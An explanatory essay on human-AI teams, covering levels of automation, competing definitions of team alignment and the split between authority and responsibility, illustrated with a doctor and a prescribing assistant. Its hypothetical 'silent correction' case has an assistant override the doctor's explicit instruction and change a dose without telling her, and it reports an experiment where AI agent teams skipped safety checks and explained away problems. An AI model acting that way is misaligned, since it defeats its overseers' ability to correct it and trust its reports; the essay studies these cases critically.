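# When a human-AI team counts as aligned and who is responsible inside it

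## How people and automated systems share a task

A human-AI team is a person and an AI system whose actions jointly determine one outcome. Human factors researchers studied pairs of this kind for decades before modern AI existed, working with autopilots, power stations and remote-controlled undersea vehicles. Most of the vocabulary for dividing a task between a person and a machine still comes from their field. The word "team" does not imply that the machine is a person. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) compares such a team to a human and a working animal, and adds that calling a machine a teammate does not mean giving up control over it.

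When a doctor prescribes with an AI assistant, the assistant reads the patient's record, checks the proposed drug against everything the patient already takes, and calculates a dose. The doctor has examined the patient and knows things that aren't in the record, such as that the last drug made him too dizzy to drive. The final prescription depends on both of them. A wrong dose can come from a software error or from a doctor who approves without reading. It can also come from information that isn't shared, for instance when the doctor knows of an allergy but doesn't enter it, assuming that the software will catch it.

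### Supervisory control

Much of the doctor's work in this pair is overseeing a system that does the detailed work. This is called supervisory control, in which a human sets goals, monitors an automated system and intervenes when needed. The idea comes from 1960s research on teleoperators, machines such as mechanical arms that a person operates from a distance. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, credit the analogy behind the name to a 1967 paper by William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan. In this analogy, a manager gives staff a general directive, and the staff turn it into detailed actions and report back in summary. A computer can take the place of the staff, and the more capable it is, the less the manager has to deal with the details.

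In the strict sense of the term, the computer closes a control loop by sensing, acting, sensing the result and correcting itself without waiting for the human. A system that read a patient's blood glucose every few minutes and adjusted an insulin drip would qualify. A looser sense also includes computers that condense data for display or expand a short command into detailed steps, with no immediate feedback. The prescribing assistant fits this looser sense. Sheridan and Hennessy note that the supervisor may be unable to tell the two kinds of system apart, since she sees and acts only through the computer in both.

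The supervisor has five roles, which are to plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. The doctor plans when she decides to bring down the patient's blood pressure without straining his kidneys. She teaches when she enters that goal and its limits into the assistant (the 1984 report calls this role "instruct"). She monitors the proposals and lab results, making small corrections, and intervenes when she overrides a proposal or takes the case back. She learns when she notices over some months that the assistant sets doses too high for frail patients, and she then plans the next case differently. Monitoring and small corrections repeat with little or no delay, the supervisor returns to teaching after an intervention, and learning affects planning only over long intervals.

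Machines can also take over parts of the supervisor's job. In a nuclear power plant, electronics trigger the emergency safeguards when a fault is extreme, while the operators handle the follow-up and milder failures themselves. So it helps to have a way to describe how much the machine does.

### Levels of automation

A level of automation is a point on a scale that runs from fully manual to fully automatic performance of a function. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed a scale with ten levels in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. The table below lists six of them, adapted from Sheridan's simplified 1992 wording as reproduced in Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003). The right-hand column applies them to the doctor's case.

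| Level | What the computer does | The prescribing assistant at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | The doctor chooses the drug and writes the order alone |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen shows one drug and dose, and the doctor writes the order |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | The order goes to the pharmacy when the doctor clicks "approve" |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The order goes out after ten minutes unless the doctor stops it |
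| 7 | Acts, then informs the human | The order goes out and the doctor receives a notice |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the human | The order goes out and the doctor has no part in it |

Moving from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when the doctor does nothing. At level 5 she is *in the loop*, so the machine can't act until she approves, and at level 6 she is *on the loop*, so it acts unless she vetoes the action. If an emergency calls her away for an hour, the patient goes without his drug at level 5, while at level 6 he gets a drug that no human has checked. Which is worse depends on the drug and the patient, though people who assess risk usually treat the veto arrangement as riskier. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, give an AI system the lowest risk score for autonomy if a human must be in the loop for every action, a middle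 score if a human on the loop can intervene, and the highest if nobody oversees it in real time.

A single number for a whole system hides a good deal. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore separate four functions, each of which can have its own level:

- acquiring information
- analysing it
- choosing an action
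- carrying the action out

The prescribing assistant might collect lab results without help, compute kidney function and flag drug interactions with almost no help, suggest a single drug (level 4), and leave the ordering entirely to the doctor (level 1). Calling it "a level 4 system" would describe only one of its four functions.

The collision-avoidance system on an airliner is one real case of such a mixture. It detects nearby traffic and selects a manoeuvre, such as a climb, by itself, but it cannot move the aircraft. The pilots should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds, and they may disregard the advice if they are certain it is wrong, so Inagaki places the system at level 4.

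Automating the early functions can matter as much as automating the late ones. If an engine catches fire during take-off, some aircraft delay the fire bell until the plane reaches a certain height, such as 400 feet, so that it does not distract the pilots. This is probably wise, but it means the designer has chosen in advance what the pilots will know when they decide. Similarly, a doctor whose assistant filters the lab results has full authority over the prescription but cannot consider a result she never sees.

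Keeping the last function manual also has risks. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded to a ground-proximity alert with full thrust but left the speed brake extended from their descent, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki argues that a mechanism that retracted the brake automatically could have prevented the crash, since hardly any situation calls for full thrust and the speed brake together.

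### Sharing, trading and changing the division of work

Levels of automation describe how much the machine does, but not whether the human and the machine act at the same time. They work on the same function at once in *shared control* and take turns performing it in *traded control*.

A person and a machine can share control in several ways. Power steering extends what the driver can do, while a lane-keeping system reduces the driver's effort by adding a little torque to the steering wheel. The two can also split a function, as when the driver steers and the car holds the speed. On long flights, pilots trade control with the automation. They usually handle both course and altitude at take-off, let the automation manage altitude during the climb, often hand over both while cruising, and may take one back for the descent. The doctor shares control if she picks the drug while the assistant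 computes the dose, and trades it if the assistant renews routine prescriptions overnight and she takes over in the morning. Neither arrangement is better everywhere, and the choice is still disputed for cars. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) presents it as a debate.

Many systems have *fixed automation*, meaning the designer divides the work once and the division doesn't change. Inagaki describes three traditional ways of doing this. Designers can give each function to whichever party performs it better, a method that goes back to a 1951 list by the psychologist Paul Fitts of what people and machines are each good at. They can automate everything they know how to automate and leave the rest to the human. Or they can divide the work by cost. With all three methods, designers decide who does what but not when. For example, a doctor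 who judges doses better than the software in the morning may not do so at the end of a night shift.

*Adaptive automation* changes the division of work between human and machine during operation. The idea dates from a project at the University of Illinois that began in 1974 with US Air Force sponsorship. Its researchers wanted to put AI into cockpits, and they found that the pilot and the computer sometimes chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action. Fitts's list was little help in resolving these conflicts, because often either party could have done the task acceptably.

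Inagaki calls a change in the division of work adaptive only if it follows some criterion, such as the operator's workload or performance. In his counterexample, a crew has set up an automatic landing when strong winds force a switch to a runway without the equipment for it. The pilots must now fly the approach by hand, over mountains and under time pressure. Nothing about the pilots' capacity prompted this change, and it added to their workload at a bad time. An adaptive prescribing assistant might drop from level 6 to level 5 when a patient has kidney disease, or when the doctor has let thirty orders in a row pass without opening one.

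In *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013), Raja Parasuraman reviews studies in which adaptive automation at least partly reduced some known problems with automation, including uneven workload, complacency and poor awareness of the situation. One issue he lists as unresolved is whether the system or the user should drive adaptation, which is partly a question about who has the authority to reassign control.

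### What the level scales leave out

Level scales have drawn heavy criticism, mainly because they divide work into slots and don't capture how team members depend on each other. Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, make this criticism of the levels of driving automation that US regulators use, which run from 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, while the driver supervises, judges when the automation should be off, and takes over the entire task immediately when necessary. Canellas and Haga compare this to a two-person assignment in which only your partner has the instructions, you may have to finish the job without notice, and any failure is your fault. The levels assign every part of the task, but the human may not be able to do the part assigned to them, since people lose attention and skill when they mostly watch.

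In a clinic, for example, "level 5" means that the doctor must approve each order. It doesn't specify whether she can see why the assistant chose a drug, whether she has four seconds or four minutes to decide, or whether the assistant receives anything she learned from examining the patient. Two prescribing systems could both be at level 5 and still differ greatly in how often patients are harmed.

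Another criticism of the levels is that they do not predict much. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, re-examined a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that supporters cite as evidence that performance varies regularly with the level of automation. Only four of the 18 had participants other than students. To these four, Jamieson and Skraaning added their own simulator study with licensed nuclear operators, and compared how routine performance ranked against the degree of automation. Three of the five studies showed no correlation, one showed a perfect positive correlation and one a strong negative one. Five studies are few, and Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the levels may predict performance well for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but the case for prediction looks weak for skilled work in complex settings.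 They also report that several airlines wrote strict level definitions into their cockpit policies and later dropped them, because pilots combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in ways that do not fit a single scale of levels.

Defenders of the levels accept some of these criticisms. According to Canellas and Haga, Sheridan himself wrote in 2018 that the levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation", and he named the driving categories as levels that do not suit their context. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that simplifying the model in some places and elaborating it in others can address some of the doubts about its usefulness. David Kaber, an engineer whose own concerns about the levels prompted much of this debate, still defended them as handy and as the best thing researchers had to offer designers.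 Jamieson and Skraaning reply, reasonably, that the levels are poor predictors whether or not a replacement exists.

Kaber's later position is easier to accept. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019), he recommends using levels at the concept stage, when designers are sketching which functions could go to whom, and other methods at later stages. One of these is interdependence analysis, which examines what each party needs from the other to do its part. This seems about right, because the evidence against the levels concerns their use in forecasting performance, not their use as names. Someone who hears that an assistant runs at level 6 knows what happens if the doctor stays silent, but whether she is in any position to use her veto has to be examined separately.

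### The scales for AI agents

Recent scales for AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps with some independence, reuse much of this older work, and Liu and colleagues explicitly trace them back to 1978 and 2000. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, name five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The approver is involved only in consequential actions and obstacles that the agent cannot clear alone, and the observer's only control is an emergency off-switch. They treat the level as a design choice separate from capability, so a very capable agent that must consult its user before every step still has low autonomy. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) uses a scale from L0 to L5, on which an L3 agent can decide when to return control to the human, which amounts to traded control.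 Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026), in *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, map their five levels directly onto the older ten, with a "passive tool" at level 1, a "delegated executor" at levels 5 and 6, and an "autonomous orchestrator" at levels 8 to 10. They add separate permissions to break a task into parts, to start new tasks, and to rearrange the collaboration itself, which the 1978 scale does not distinguish. The labels need some care because, as the side-by-side listing in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) shows, the "consultant" is the AI on one scale and the user on another.

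All of these scales describe what the machine may do. AI alignment research uses a separate term, *intent alignment*, for whether an AI is trying to do what its user wants. A prescribing assistant can be intent-aligned at level 4 or level 7 and still contribute to a bad prescription, because it may lack a fact that the doctor never entered, or the doctor may want the wrong thing.

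## What it means for a human-AI team to be aligned

Intent alignment describes only the AI, so it doesn't define what would make the whole team aligned. The literature has no settled definition either. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and found definitions that were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. This section separates four accounts of what could make a human-AI team aligned, because they lead to different conclusions about the same prescriptions.

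### Four accounts of team alignment

On the *intent account*, a team is aligned when its AI is trying to do what the user wants. The idea comes from *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018), which calls an AI A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." This definition concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. If A buys apples because it believes H likes them, A is aligned even if H prefers oranges. An aligned AI would also consider asking first, weighing how much the choice matters to H against how annoying the question would be. Christiano admits that the definition is very imprecise, since it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine and even less clear what "what H wants" means. He defines alignment for an AI, so using his definition to test a whole team extends it.

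On the *agreement account*, a team is aligned to the extent that its members' goals are compatible. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, turn this into a number. They take a population of agents, human or artificial, and a "problem area" such as gun control or grocery shopping. They then ask how likely two randomly chosen agents are to hold conflicting goals in that area. In the simplest version each agent has at most one goal, and any two different goals exclude each other. If $|\Omega|$ is the size of the population and $|G_i|$ is the number of agents who hold goal $i$, out of $k$ goals, the probability of misalignment is

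$$P = \frac{\sum_{i=2}^{k}\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} 2\,|G_i|\,|G_j|}{|\Omega|^2}$$

Suppose a doctor wants to bill an insurer for a drug that the patient never receives, and her assistant has adopted the same goal. In a population of just these two, no goals conflict and the score is 0. Adding the insurer, who wants to pay only for real treatment, puts two agents on one side and one on the other, so the score is (2 × 2 × 1)/3² = 4/9, or about 0.44. If the patient joins the insurer's side, it becomes (2 × 2 × 2)/4² = 0.5. The fraud is the same in all three calculations, but the score changes with the population. Kierans and colleagues intend this, since an AI system can be aligned with some people and misaligned with others.

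The measure has some flaws. A doctor and an assistant who conflict completely get a score of (2 × 1 × 1)/2² = 0.5, though one would expect 1, because the formula allows the random draw to pick the same agent twice. The text describes drawing without replacement. An extension that weights goals by importance has a worse problem. In the driving example, a car and a pedestrian both want to avoid colliding, with weights of 0.5 and 0.9. Their misalignment score is 0.70, the average of the weights, but it should be 0 because a goal never conflicts with itself under the paper's definition.

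On the *outcome account*, a team is aligned with a reference standard to the extent that its joint behaviour serves that standard. The reference standard is the set of interests or values by which someone judges the team, such as the doctor's wishes or the interests of everyone affected. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, give a formal version. Ordinary alignment training scores a single output $y$ for a prompt $x$, and the human appears mainly as a source of ratings. They propose scoring the whole course of the joint work instead, by choosing the AI's behaviour to maximise

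$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r^*(x_t,\, a^{H}_t,\, a^{AI}_t;\, \tau_{<t})\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a^{H}_t$ and $a^{AI}_t$ are what the human and the AI do, and $\tau_{<t}$ is everything that happened before. The reward for suggesting a dose can therefore depend on whether the doctor checks it and on how she came to trust the assistant. The formula does not specify who chooses the reward $r^*$. The reference standard addresses that question.

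On the *correction account*, a team is aligned when its members correct and limit each other well. In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue that a person and the AI she relies on form one cognitive unit, and that alignment belongs to the "co-regulation" of this unit, in which each side constrains the other. The human keeps goal-setting and value judgements, while the AI contributes pattern recognition and fast synthesis. Their main reason is that an AI that filters information influences a person's thinking before she starts to deliberate, so she cannot oversee it from a neutral position. They reject the reply that supervisory control, with suitable levels of automation, already deals with this, because they think the tool can change the mental strategies the human needs to supervise it.

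Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated their framework directly, and measuring co-regulation looks difficult. They suggest the statistical dependence between the human's decisions and the AI's as one index of how tightly the pair is coupled. A doctor who approves everything the AI recommends would score very high, so the index can't distinguish good correction from none.

Li and Song (2025), in *Co-Alignment*, built a working system in which both sides adapt, within limits. Training penalises either side for moving too far from its starting behaviour. The human's penalty is proportional to

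$$\max\left(0,\; D_{KL}(\pi^{H}\,\|\,\pi^{H}_0) - \tau_H\right)$$

where $D_{KL}$ measures how far the human's current policy $\pi^H$ has moved from the original $\pi^H_0$, and $\tau_H$ is the amount of movement that goes unpenalised. In the main experiment, an AI that sees only the nearby squares of an 8-by-8 grid has to reach a goal, helped by messages from a partner who sees the whole map. The mutually adapting pair succeeded in 85.5% of runs, against 70.3% for a pair in which only the AI adapted.

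This is weak evidence about people, because the "human" in the grid was a neural network. The comparison pair also lacked several other parts of the system, including an automated instructor. It is hard to see how anyone would set $\tau_H$ for a real doctor, though a hospital could ask her to write some prescriptions without the assistant every few months and could then compare them with her earlier ones.

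### Four prescriptions

The accounts are easiest to compare on cases that put pressure on them.

- **Misremembered dose.** The doctor wants a safe starting dose, which is 2 mg, but remembers it as 20 mg. The assistant has no dosing reference for this drug and places the order.
- **Fraud.** The doctor bills an insurer for a drug that the patient never receives, and the assistant prepares the claim as told.
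- **Silent correction.** The doctor orders 20 mg by mistake, having told the assistant never to change an order without asking. The vendor built the assistant to enforce dosing guidelines whatever doctors want. It changes the order to 2 mg without telling her, and the patient does well.
- **Slow shift.** The assistant puts the drugs it expects the doctor to approve fastest at the top of its list, and these tend to be heavily advertised ones. After a year she prefers them to cheaper drugs that work equally well.

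The table takes the interests of everyone affected as the reference standard for the outcome account.

| Case | Intent account | Agreement account | Outcome account | Correction account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misremembered dose | Aligned | Aligned | Not aligned in this case | Not aligned |
| Fraud | Aligned | Aligned as a pair, misaligned if the insurer counts | Not aligned | Depends on what they correct |
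| Silent correction | Not aligned | Aligned on the patient's health, misaligned on who sets the dose | Aligned in this case | Not aligned |
| Slow shift | Unclear | Increasingly aligned | Probably not aligned | Not aligned |

Some of these verdicts depend on details. If the assistant had the correct dose on file and noticed the error, placing the order without asking would no longer be intent-aligned. The doctor wants a safe dose, so an assistant trying to do what she wants would check with her. In the silent correction, the assistant fails on intent because of the vendor's design. If it had instead changed the dose because it believed she would want this despite her instruction, the case would be harder to judge. The verdict would depend on how much explicit orders count in deciding "what she wants".

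The fraud case is awkward for the correction account because the doctor and the assistant might be excellent at correcting each other. The assistant might catch a wrong billing code, and the doctor might fix an implausible date. If alignment means this kind of mutual correction, they count as well aligned even while committing fraud. Gutoreva and colleagues could answer that mutual constraint should cover goals as well as mistakes, but they also leave value judgements to the human, whose values are the problem here. Whether the assistant should refuse to take part is a question about authority.

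The agreement account does worst on the slow shift. As the doctor's preferences move towards the top of the assistant's list, the two conflict less and the score improves. It would improve by the same amount if the assistant had learned her preferences instead. The correction account handles this case best because it covers how each member changes the other.

Agreement can also get in the way of correction. An assistant that usually agrees with the doctor may win her trust, but one that never disagrees can't catch her mistakes. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) gives these jobs to separate AI models, one specialised in building trust and the other in correcting errors. Li, Zhu and Narechania (2026), in *Alignment-Process-Outcome*, similarly argue that a team whose members agree closely may progress smoothly but settle too early on a mediocre solution, while a team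 that starts out confused may find a better one through detours. Their argument is based on a conceptual model of collaboration, not on data, but it fits the doctor's case. If she and the assistant favour the same drug from the start, neither has much reason to look at alternatives.

The outcome account seems the most useful of the four for judging a team, if the standard is explicit. The others describe things that often help produce a good outcome. Below, "team alignment" means joint behaviour that serves a stated standard.

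### Why intent alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient

Intent alignment is not sufficient for team alignment, and the first two cases fail for different reasons. In the misremembered-dose case, neither member knows the correct dose. In the fraud case, both members have all the information they need, but the doctor's goal is bad.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, offers terms for this difference. He uses the principal-agent framework from economics, in which a principal, such as an employer, delegates work to an agent. Misalignment can arise along three axes: the objectives the system pursues, the information that passes between it and its principals, and the choice of whose interests count. An agent with exactly the principal's goals can still act against her wishes if one of them knows something the other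 does not. The misremembered dose is a failure of information and the fraud is a failure over whose interests count, so work on the AI's motives alone would fix neither.

Intent alignment is not necessary either. In the silent correction, the assistant was enforcing a guideline, not trying to do what the doctor wanted, yet the patient received the right dose. This could have been luck, because a rigid guideline would eventually harm a patient with unusual needs. But a team can also produce good results reliably without an intent-aligned AI. If an assistant favours its vendor's products, but the doctor knows this and checks every suggestion against an independent reference, their prescriptions may be good year after year.

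Intent alignment still matters. When the AI is trying to help, pointing out a mistake is usually enough to get it fixed. With the biased assistant, good results depend on the doctor continuing to check, and the checking may stop when she is tired or someone less careful takes over.

### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents an influential formal model that treats a human and a robot as one team playing a game, now usually called an assistance game. Before the game begins, a starting state $s$ and a parameter $\theta$, which encodes what the human cares about, are drawn at random. Only the human sees $\theta$, though both players know in advance how likely each value is. At every step, the players see the current state, choose their actions, observe each other's choices, and receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H,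 a^R; \theta)$. The state then changes. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that together maximise the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

Because the human and the robot share the reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, without a separate rule requiring either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a human and a robot who make paperclips worth $\theta$ each and staples worth $1-\theta$ each. The human goes first and can make two items in total. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

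Suppose that every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, and that the human's actual value is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1.00. But if she makes two staples and the robot assumes she is acting as if alone, it will infer only that $\theta$ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25. It would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9, for a team total of 46.92. She does better to make one of each. This loses 0.02 on her own move, but it shows the robot that she is nearly indifferent, so the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, for a team total of 51.

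The best human behaviour in a team can differ from the best behaviour alone. An earlier model treated the human as part of the robot's environment, but in this one she makes decisions and has reasons to teach the robot. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies a version in which the players take turns, and describes the solution as a "team strategy." What the robot should infer from an action depends on the human's whole strategy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else. The model is also becoming usable at larger scales. Earlier studies used around ten possible goals or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) worked with about $10^{400}$.

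The game assumes a good deal about the human:

- She knows what she wants completely and from the beginning.
- What she wants stays the same throughout.
- In an optimal solution, she makes no mistakes in pursuing it.
- She and the robot can coordinate perfectly on a joint plan before she learns $\theta$.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a real system would have to deal with coordination problems that the optimal solution leaves out. The solution also assumes that the human plays optimally, so a modeller would have to add the mistakes of a doctor who misremembers doses to the game. A fixed $\theta$ cannot represent the change in the doctor's preferences in the slow shift. And if $\theta$ includes a desire for the insurer's money, the optimal team defrauds the insurer efficiently.

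The assistance game is therefore best understood as the outcome account with the user's own wishes as the standard. It also assumes an AI whose only objective is the human's reward, so it models what such an AI should do once someone has managed to build it. It captures the information problem well, particularly the human's part in solving it.

### Whose standard counts

The user's wishes are the most common reference standard, partly because they are the easiest to observe. But one person can have different kinds of wishes. A 2026 research brief from IEAI, an institute for AI ethics in Munich, distinguishes revealed preferences, which people show through their choices, from ideal preferences, which they would have if they were rational and informed. A doctor who approves a suggested drug after four seconds at the end of a night shift reveals a preference for that drug, but she might choose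 differently if she were rested and had the full record in front of her.

A team that serves her considered values would sometimes have to act against her clicks, and someone would have to decide what those values are. That decision is easiest when she can confirm it herself. If she learns how the assistant's list has changed her prescribing and wishes it had not, her considered values differ from her current preferences. If she looks at the evidence and still prefers the newer drugs, it is much harder to argue that the team fails her by prescribing them.

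The broadest standard is the interests of everyone affected, which for a prescription includes at least the patient and whoever pays. LaCroix argues that the useful question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up for it. He concludes that alignment is mainly a problem of governance, in which institutions have to keep negotiating between people whose interests differ. He is right about the fraud, where no technical improvement could satisfy both the doctor and the insurer. His conclusion may be too strong for cases like the misremembered dose, where doctor, patient and insurer all want the same thing and a dosing reference would have solved the problem.

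*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to a robot that acts for several humans with different payoffs. Impossibility theorems from voting theory apply to such games, and the humans may have reason to mislead the robot about what they want. For example, a patient who slightly prefers one drug might act as if the alternative were unbearable. In one of the paper's games, the humans first demonstrate their preferences by choosing among options, and the robot then maximises the sum of their payoffs. A person who pretends to prefer an option has to live with it during the demonstration, which reduces the incentive to lie. This doesn't settle whether summing payoffs is fair, or who gets to be one of the humans in the game.

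Anyone judging whether a team is aligned should name the standard they are using, because no standard is neutral. The fraudulent pair is aligned with the doctor's wishes but misaligned with the insurer's interests, and calling it just "aligned" would hide this.

### One outcome or many

A single good outcome is poor evidence of alignment. The silent correction gave one patient the right dose, but suppose the assistant silently changes 100 orders in a year and is right about 90 of them. In the other ten, the doctor had a reason for her original order, such as a patient who has taken the higher dose safely for years. If the assistant had told her about each change, she could have restored those ten orders, and she might also have learned from the 90. So even by the standard of patients' health, silently correcting orders is probably a worse policy than correcting them and telling the doctor.

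Chen and colleagues define the reward over the whole interaction because an action that the user prefers at the moment can lead to worse results later, for instance by encouraging her to rely on the AI too much. Expressing uncertainty or asking a question may annoy her now but improve the work over months.

*Measuring Human-AI Alignment as an Early Indicator for Effective Collaboration* (2026), a position paper on software teams, instead defines alignment as how faithfully an AI teammate's possible actions, outputs and constraints match human expectations and the project's constraints. It proposes measuring this from specifications and prompts before the work begins. This would take little effort and could catch some problems early, such as an assistant with permission to change orders when it should only suggest changes. It could not detect the slow shift, because the doctor's changing preferences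 are not in the assistant's specification.

Team alignment is therefore better understood as a disposition. A team is aligned with a standard if it would tend to serve that standard across the situations it is likely to face, including those where one member makes a mistake. A hospital can only estimate this from a sample of cases, which should include difficult ones.

### Misalignment and plain error

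If alignment is about outcomes, there must be a rule for which bad outcomes count as misalignment. If all of them did, the word would be nearly useless, since any doctor will sometimes lose a patient to a rare reaction that nobody could have foreseen. The intent account already has a clear rule, which is that mistakes of knowledge and skill never count as misalignment.

One workable test for telling error from misalignment is to imagine giving both members of the team the relevant fact. If a doctor who ordered an overdose learns that the correct dose is 2 mg, she changes the order at once, which suggests that the overdose was an error. Telling a fraudulent doctor that the patient never received the drug changes nothing, because she already knew. Her fraud comes from what she wants, so it is misalignment relative to the insurer's interests.

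The test is less clear when errors repeat. Suppose the doctor enters doses from memory every day, the assistant never has a dosing reference, and a patient is harmed every few months. Each overdose is an error that one fact would have prevented, but the tendency to repeat it is a property of the team, which is set up so that it keeps missing that fact. By the outcome account, the team is misaligned with the patients' interests, even though nobody wants them harmed.

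The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019 show how much a judgment about alignment depends on whether one considers an automatic system alone or the whole arrangement around it. A faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and an automatic system repeatedly pushed the nose down, as designed. Taken alone, the system made an error because it had bad data. But it relied on a single sensor, and before the first crash Boeing had not told pilots that the system existed. The aircraft and its crew were badly prepared for a failure that was likely to happen eventually, which looks more like misalignment of the whole arrangement than bad luck.

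Grace's AI Impacts post *Misalignment and misuse* (2020) lists three categories that people often use for AI disasters. In misuse, the people involved wanted the bad outcome. In misalignment, the AI wanted it and its creators did not. In an accident, those in power did not want it and it happened through error. She argues that these categories are less helpful for specific scenarios. In her example, a businessman named Bob gets a thriving business and a misaligned AI gets control of future resources, while everyone else loses out. The outcome required both Bob's indifference to others and the AI's bad values, so the question of whose values caused it has no good answer. A milder version could occur in a clinic if a doctor who doesn't care about costs works with an AI assistant that pushes expensive drugs.

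### Judging the team and the AI separately

A serious objection to the outcome account is that a careful human can mask how dangerous an AI is. Suppose an assistant proposes a lethal dose once in every 200 orders, and the doctor catches it every time. The team's record is spotless, so the team is aligned by the outcome account. The hospital might then raise the assistant from level 5, where the doctor must approve each order, to level 7, where it acts and informs her afterwards. The next lethal order would go out before anyone had read it. The objection also applies to the proposal by Gutoreva and colleagues that alignment research should shift its unit of analysis from the AI to the whole human-AI system.

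The best reply is to accept the point and assess both the team and the assistant on its own. A doctor and an assistant can prescribe well together even if the assistant behaves badly when nobody corrects it. This matters most when the hospital is about to change the doctor, the workload or the level of automation.

The reverse inference fails too, as a recent experiment with teams made up only of AI agents shows. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They told the models to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the models had to choose a trade-off. Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers,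 all running on the same model.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's software caught about 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's software did. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and only about one point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the finished system was safe, and more likely to ignore or explain away problems outside their own part. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent with authority to fix problems anywhere in the system.

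No humans took part, so the size of these gaps is not evidence about doctors. But the experiment shows that members who behave well alone can form a team that behaves much worse. The gap for the same model varied a good deal between tasks, so testing members individually would not have predicted it. A hospital that wanted to check both levels could audit every suggestion the assistant makes, including those the doctor rejects, and separately audit the prescriptions that reach patients.

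## Who has authority, and when the machine may take it over

A hospital can move its prescribing assistant from level 5 to level 7 without changing the software, by permitting it to send orders that no doctor has approved. This kind of permission is authority, and human factors researchers who work on highly automated cars distinguish it from three other things that people easily confuse with it.

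### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

*Ability* means having the skill and resources to notice what is happening, choose a suitable action and carry it out. A doctor with four seconds per order therefore has less ability to check prescriptions than the same doctor with four minutes. *Authority* covers what a person or machine may do. *Control* means steering the situation towards a preferred result. A doctor who could veto an order and has permission to, but hasn't looked at the screen, has ability and authority without control. *Responsibility* starts as a duty to look after something, and afterwards other people may hold someone to account for how it went.

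The researchers' main rule is that responsibility should not exceed authority, and authority should not exceed ability. The three have no common unit, so the rule is easiest to apply to parts of a task. Nobody should have to answer for a part they had no permission to influence, or have permission to do a part they can't do. This is a design principle, not an experimental finding, but breaking it causes familiar problems.

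An assistant with data only on adults has more authority than ability if the hospital lets it set doses for children. The automatic system on the Boeing 737 MAX had the same problem, since it could push the nose down but couldn't measure where the nose was pointing when its only sensor was faulty.

At level 7 the doctor learns of an order only after it has gone out. If the hospital holds her to account for every order in her name, she has more responsibility than authority. At level 6 she has the authority to veto any order, but she lacks the ability to use it if 300 orders an hour appear on her screen. In the extreme case, the machine does the whole job while the human keeps all the responsibility.

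The rule allows someone to have less authority than ability. A junior surgeon who could operate alone may still need a senior's permission. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how ExxonMobil applies this to AI agents. Reviewers first rate an agent's technical capability on a five-level scale. They then choose a permitted level at or below that rating, depending on how much harm the agent could do and how easily someone could reverse it. An agent that commits changes to a code repository can have more freedom than one that runs commands in a chemical plant.

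Zheng and colleagues add that an agent's permitted level should never exceed the accountability the organisation is prepared to accept. This is compatible with the older rule, in which authority limits accountability, because the two rules concern different parties. The agent can't answer for anything itself, so some person or organisation has to be accountable for each piece of authority it receives.

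### Control authority and change authority

*Control authority* is permission to carry out part of a shared task, and *change authority* is permission to alter how control is divided. At level 5, the doctor and the assistant both have control authority over parts of an order. Whoever can switch the assistant to level 6 has change authority, and in many hospitals this would be a committee or the IT department, not the doctor.

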